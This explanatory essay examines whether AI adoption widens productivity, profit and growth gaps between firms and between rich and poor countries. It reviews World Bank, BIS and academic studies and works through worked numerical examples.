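Studies of Chinese firms are closer to the question, but several have similar problems. Zhai and Liu, whose study the World Bank also cites, used patent codes to identify AI, according to Luo and colleagues. This method can understate how much AI helps small firms, because firms without AI patents may use AI tools they bought. If AI raised productivity by 4 percent at every firm that used it, and half of small firms without AI patents used bought tools, comparing small firms with and without AI patents would show a gain of only about 2 percent.

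Wang, Sun and Xu find that AI raised total factor productivity at 938 listed Chinese manufacturers between 2011 and 2020. Zeng and colleagues also studied listed companies, but used a measure that partly reflects ordinary computers and software. Even the smallest listed companies are much larger than most Chinese firms, so comparing large and small listed companies leaves out businesses like the container factory. Xu and Han, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Total Factor Productivity*, add that earlier research often looks at one trait at a time. If large firms also have better data, for example, the data might explain a difference that looks like an effect of size.

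An American study, *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026), has a better measure of AI use because it records when firms installed AI products. Adopters went on to apply for more patents than other firms, and the effects were not concentrated among larger, high-tech or financially stronger firms. This result concerns innovation in a rich country, so it doesn't show that AI would help small firms in emerging economies equally. But the Chinese evidence is too weak to support a general rule that large and productive firms gain most.

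### Why weaker workers can gain while weaker owners lose

In many experiments on single tasks, AI helps weaker workers most. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), reports gains of 21 to 67 percent for junior software developers and 7 to 26 percent for senior ones. The World Bank cites a study of taxi drivers in which an AI navigation system reduced the productivity gap between more and less skilled drivers by 14 percent.

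In these experiments, someone else had already decided what the worker should do. Suppose a chatbot's replies to customers score 70 out of 100. A clerk whose own replies score 50 can reach 70 by sending the chatbot's version, while a clerk who already scores 80 gains little except time. The tool therefore most helps workers whose own replies would be worse than the chatbot's.

A business owner has to choose the task as well as carry it out. Suppose a chatbot suggests four changes to a shop. One would raise profit by 20 percent, and each of the others would cut it by 10 percent. An owner who picks the good one 60 percent of the time can expect

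0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = +8 percent

while one who picks at random can expect

0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5 percent

Giving both owners the same advice widened the gap between them. This would fit the Kenyan trial, in which the weaker half of owners did worse with an AI adviser.

The two patterns can also occur within one firm. Inexperienced staff may gain a lot from AI if their manager chooses the right task for it. Suppose one software firm employs only junior developers and produces 100 units of work, while another employs only senior developers and produces 150. If AI raises the first firm's output by 40 percent and the second's by 15 percent, the second firm's lead falls from 50 percent to about 23 percent. The juniors miss this gain if their manager chooses the wrong task or doesn't adopt AI.

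### Two factories over five years

Whether other firms catch up depends on when they adopt AI and how long the gains continue. Suppose the container factory adopts AI in year 1, and AI raises a firm's output per worker by 2 percent of its original level in each of the first three years of use, with no further gains after that. The factory's output per worker rises from $20,000 to $21,200. The table shows its lead over the rival that started at $16,000.

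| Year | Rival adopts in year 1 (%) | Rival adopts in year 3 (%) | Rival never adopts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 25 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 32.5 |

If the rival adopts in year 3, the extra gap disappears by year 5, but the original 25 percent gap remains. To reduce it, the rival has to gain more from AI than the factory does. If the rival gained 12 percent in total instead of 6, the factory's lead would fall to about 18 percent. The rival would have to gain 32.5 percent to draw level.

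If AI instead keeps adding 2 percent every year, a rival that starts two years late stays two years behind, and the factory's lead settles at about 30 percent (1.25 × 1.02² ≈ 1.30).

A firm that starts using a chatbot today gets the same model as one that has used chatbots for three years, so it lacks little except practice. Latecomers may stay behind for longer with tools that require them to reorganise, as poorer countries did with earlier technologies, according to Comin and Mestieri's study.

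Data could also give early adopters a lasting lead. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that firms with plenty of data keep improving their models while latecomers start with little data. This is plausible for a factory that trains its own inspection model, but less so for a grocer who buys forecasting software, because the supplier can improve the software with data from thousands of other shops.

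Even a permanent lead from AI could be small compared with existing gaps between firms. The same paper cites economist Chad Syverson's estimate that American factories at the 90th percentile of productivity in their industry are 1.92 times as productive as those at the 10th. If AI raised productivity by 4 percent at the 90th percentile and left it unchanged at the 10th, the ratio would rise to about 2.0. Surveys could miss part of the effect if the weakest firms close, since that would raise the average productivity of the survivors.

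### Prices, market shares and wages

Competition affects who benefits from AI, but it doesn't protect a firm that fails to adopt. Suppose plastic tubs sell for 10 cents each. They cost the container factory 8 cents to make and its rival 9 cents, so the factory earns 1 cent more per tub. AI then cuts the factory's cost to 7.5 cents.

| Situation | Price (cents) | Factory's profit per tub | Rival's profit per tub |
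|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the factory adopts, price unchanged | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the factory adopts, price falls | 9.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both adopt, price falls | 9.5 | 2 | 1 |

When only the factory adopts AI, it earns 1.5 cents more per tub than its rival whether or not the price falls. A lower price moves the benefit from the factory to its customers and hurts the rival. The gap can therefore widen even if the fourth claim is false, though that claim matters for whether adopters become more profitable.

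If the factory keeps its lower cost, it can undercut the rival and take the rival's customers. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* summarises American research by Autor and colleagues on "superstar firms", efficient companies that serve large markets with relatively few workers. Industries where sales became more concentrated had faster productivity growth, higher markups (prices relative to costs) and larger falls in labour's share of income. The research appeared in 2020, before ChatGPT, so it shows how technology in general might affect market shares rather than what AI has done. Small shops in emerging economies may also face less pressure from distant competitors, since a grocer whose customers arrive on foot won't lose them just because a supermarket 50 kilometres away has better forecasts.

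Wage gaps between firms would grow if firms that adopt AI shared their gains with staff. If the container factory passed on a third of the extra $1,200 per worker, its employees would earn $400 more a year, while pay at the rival would stay the same. But adopters might instead keep the money or employ fewer people.

Two studies of labour's share of income have opposite findings. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share* measures AI adoption from the annual reports of listed Chinese companies and finds that labour's share rises by 2.3 percentage points when AI intensity rises by 10. The paper reports that this is about 17 percent of the average, which implies an average labour share of only about 14 percent. That is so low that the study probably measures pay as a share of sales rather than of income. Annual reports are also a weak measure of how much AI a company uses.

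The World Bank cites European research that found labour's share falls by 0.6 to 1.6 percent each time a region's AI innovation doubles. With an average share of 52 percent, that would be about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, though the Bank gives 0.2 to 0.53. The research measures innovation in whole regions rather than use in firms, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Neither result is enough to predict wages at ordinary firms in emerging economies. To do that, researchers would need to follow pay, prices and sales at adopters and their competitors, including competitors that close.

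### From faster tasks to national productivity

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a whole country with a simple calculation:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on them

Here each task counts in proportion to its value in GDP. The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, a result about how improvements in parts of an economy add up. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used it to estimate that AI would raise American productivity by a total of 0.66 percent over ten years. If AI affects 5 percent of tasks, the low end of the range for the United States, the estimate implies a cost saving of about 13 percent:

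0.05 × 0.132 ≈ 0.0066

This estimate is now mainly useful as an example of the method, because AI has improved a great deal since 2024. If AI affected 15 percent of tasks, the top of the range, and saved 30 percent on each, the gain would be 4.5 percent, nearly seven times the estimate.

The affected share depends on exposure and on adoption. In the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), Kose and Stamm report that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent in emerging market and developing economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. Suppose the first group would gain 0.66 percent, and that adoption is half as high in the second group and a tenth as high in the third. With the same saving per task, their gains would be

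0.66 × (40 ÷ 60) × 0.5 = 0.22 percent

0.66 × (26 ÷ 60) × 0.1 ≈ 0.03 percent

The World Bank's 2026 report applied this approach to 52 countries, using their current exposure and adoption. Expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging ones. Differences in adoption accounted for two thirds of that gap, and differences in exposure for the other third. Governments can do more about adoption than exposure in the next few years, because changing the kind of work people do takes decades.

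Equal time savings can also be worth less where wages are low. A $20 monthly subscription that saves a clerk five hours a month covers its cost if she earns $10 an hour, but not if she earns $2. The formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could make the gains much larger. The gains could be smaller if workers move into industries where AI raises productivity little.

### Growth scenarios for richer and poorer countries

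Kose and Stamm assume a baseline in which total factor productivity grows by about 0.8 percent a year. In their three scenarios for 2026 to 2039, AI adds 0.6 percentage points to this rate, adds 1 point, or raises it to about 2.7 percent. The last would match the strongest ten-year productivity growth any economy has recorded.

All three scenarios assume the same gains in rich and poor countries, an assumption Kose and Stamm call especially optimistic for poorer ones. The scenarios also leave out how fast firms adopt AI and what they must invest. They therefore can't show whether AI widens the gap between countries. The World Bank's 2026 report cites the analysis as showing that poorer countries risk falling further behind, but that warning comes from Kose and Stamm's discussion of skills, infrastructure and adoption, not the scenarios.

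The 2026 report has its own chart, also credited to Kose and Stamm, with different gains for the two groups. It gives potential growth, the fastest an economy can grow without pushing up inflation:

| Group | Without AI (% a year) | Most optimistic AI scenario (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Emerging market and developing economies | 4.1 | 4.9 |

These figures are averages for the 2020s, most of which have passed. If AI's effects began only in 2026, growth in advanced economies would have to be 6 percentage points higher in each year from 2026 to 2029 to raise the decade's average by 2.4 points. The figures make more sense as the growth AI adds in a typical year once it has its full effect.

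In the optimistic scenario, emerging economies would still grow faster than advanced ones, but AI would shrink their lead from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points. They would take about 55 years to double in size relative to advanced economies, compared with about 25 without AI. In both cases, income per person would catch up more slowly than total output, because populations are growing faster in emerging economies.

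The Bank also projects the share of people who use AI. In its baseline, the gap between high-income countries and the rest grows from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035. Much of this increase follows from the assumption that use will reach 95 percent in high-income countries by 2055 but only 75 percent elsewhere. The ratio between the two rates could shrink even as the gap in points grows. For example, if use rose from 3 to 30 percent in emerging economies and from 27 to 76 percent in high-income countries, the high-income rate would go from nine times the emerging-economy rate to about two and a half times.

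Firms in emerging economies are more optimistic than these projections. In the World Bank's survey, they expected AI to raise their output by 11 percent over three years with the same staff, compared with 7 percent among American firms. Their forecasts also varied more than those of American firms, from 2 percent if AI develops slowly to 21 percent if it develops quickly. Firms with less experience of AI may find its effects harder to judge.

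### The BIS estimates for emerging economies

The BIS bulletin compares countries partly by their preparedness for AI, using an International Monetary Fund index that gives equal weight to digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. In the short run, a standard increase in preparedness raises growth by 0.6 percentage points on average in advanced economies and 0.45 points in emerging ones.

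These figures come from earlier work by Gambacorta and others on 56 economies and 16 industries. It tests whether industries that are more exposed to AI grow faster in countries that are better prepared for it, in effect a test of this model:

growth = β × (industry's exposure × country's preparedness) + other factors

However, finance and information services are among the industries most exposed to AI, and they might grow faster in countries with good networks and skilled workers even without it.

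For the longer run, the bulletin uses a model of 70 economies. The model assumes that AI raises American productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year for a decade, and calculates how gains differ elsewhere. The assumed American gain totals about 5 percent, more than seven times Acemoglu's estimate. The model also assumes that people and firms foresee the productivity gains perfectly.

If differences in preparedness persist, GDP in advanced economies rises by more than 2 percentage points relative to emerging ones. If every country halves its preparedness gap with the United States, the difference is less than 1 point. At the growth rates that the World Bank expects without AI, emerging economies grow 2.9 points a year faster than advanced ones, so a loss of 2 points would set them back by about eight months. A larger American gain from AI would lengthen the setback.

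The BIS counts Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as emerging market economies, although the World Bank classes them as high-income. All three are well prepared for AI, so averages that include them may understate how far behind low- and middle-income countries are.

Trade could spread some of the gains to countries that use little AI. *AI meets trade* (2026) models several countries and industries. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country, which would make incomes about 1 to 10 percent higher after ten years. Countries that adopt slowly still benefit from cheaper imports, but they need to use AI themselves to stay competitive in the industries it affects most. Gambacorta and colleagues cite early signs of harm to call centres and other outsourced services in India and the Philippines.

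Countries can also earn money by supplying the equipment for AI. According to the World Bank, low- and middle-income countries account for about a third of the world's exports of AI-related goods, such as chips and electronics. Thailand is among the five largest exporters in this group, although only 12 percent of its firms use AI. The export income will do little for Thai shops and factories outside that industry unless they find uses for AI themselves.
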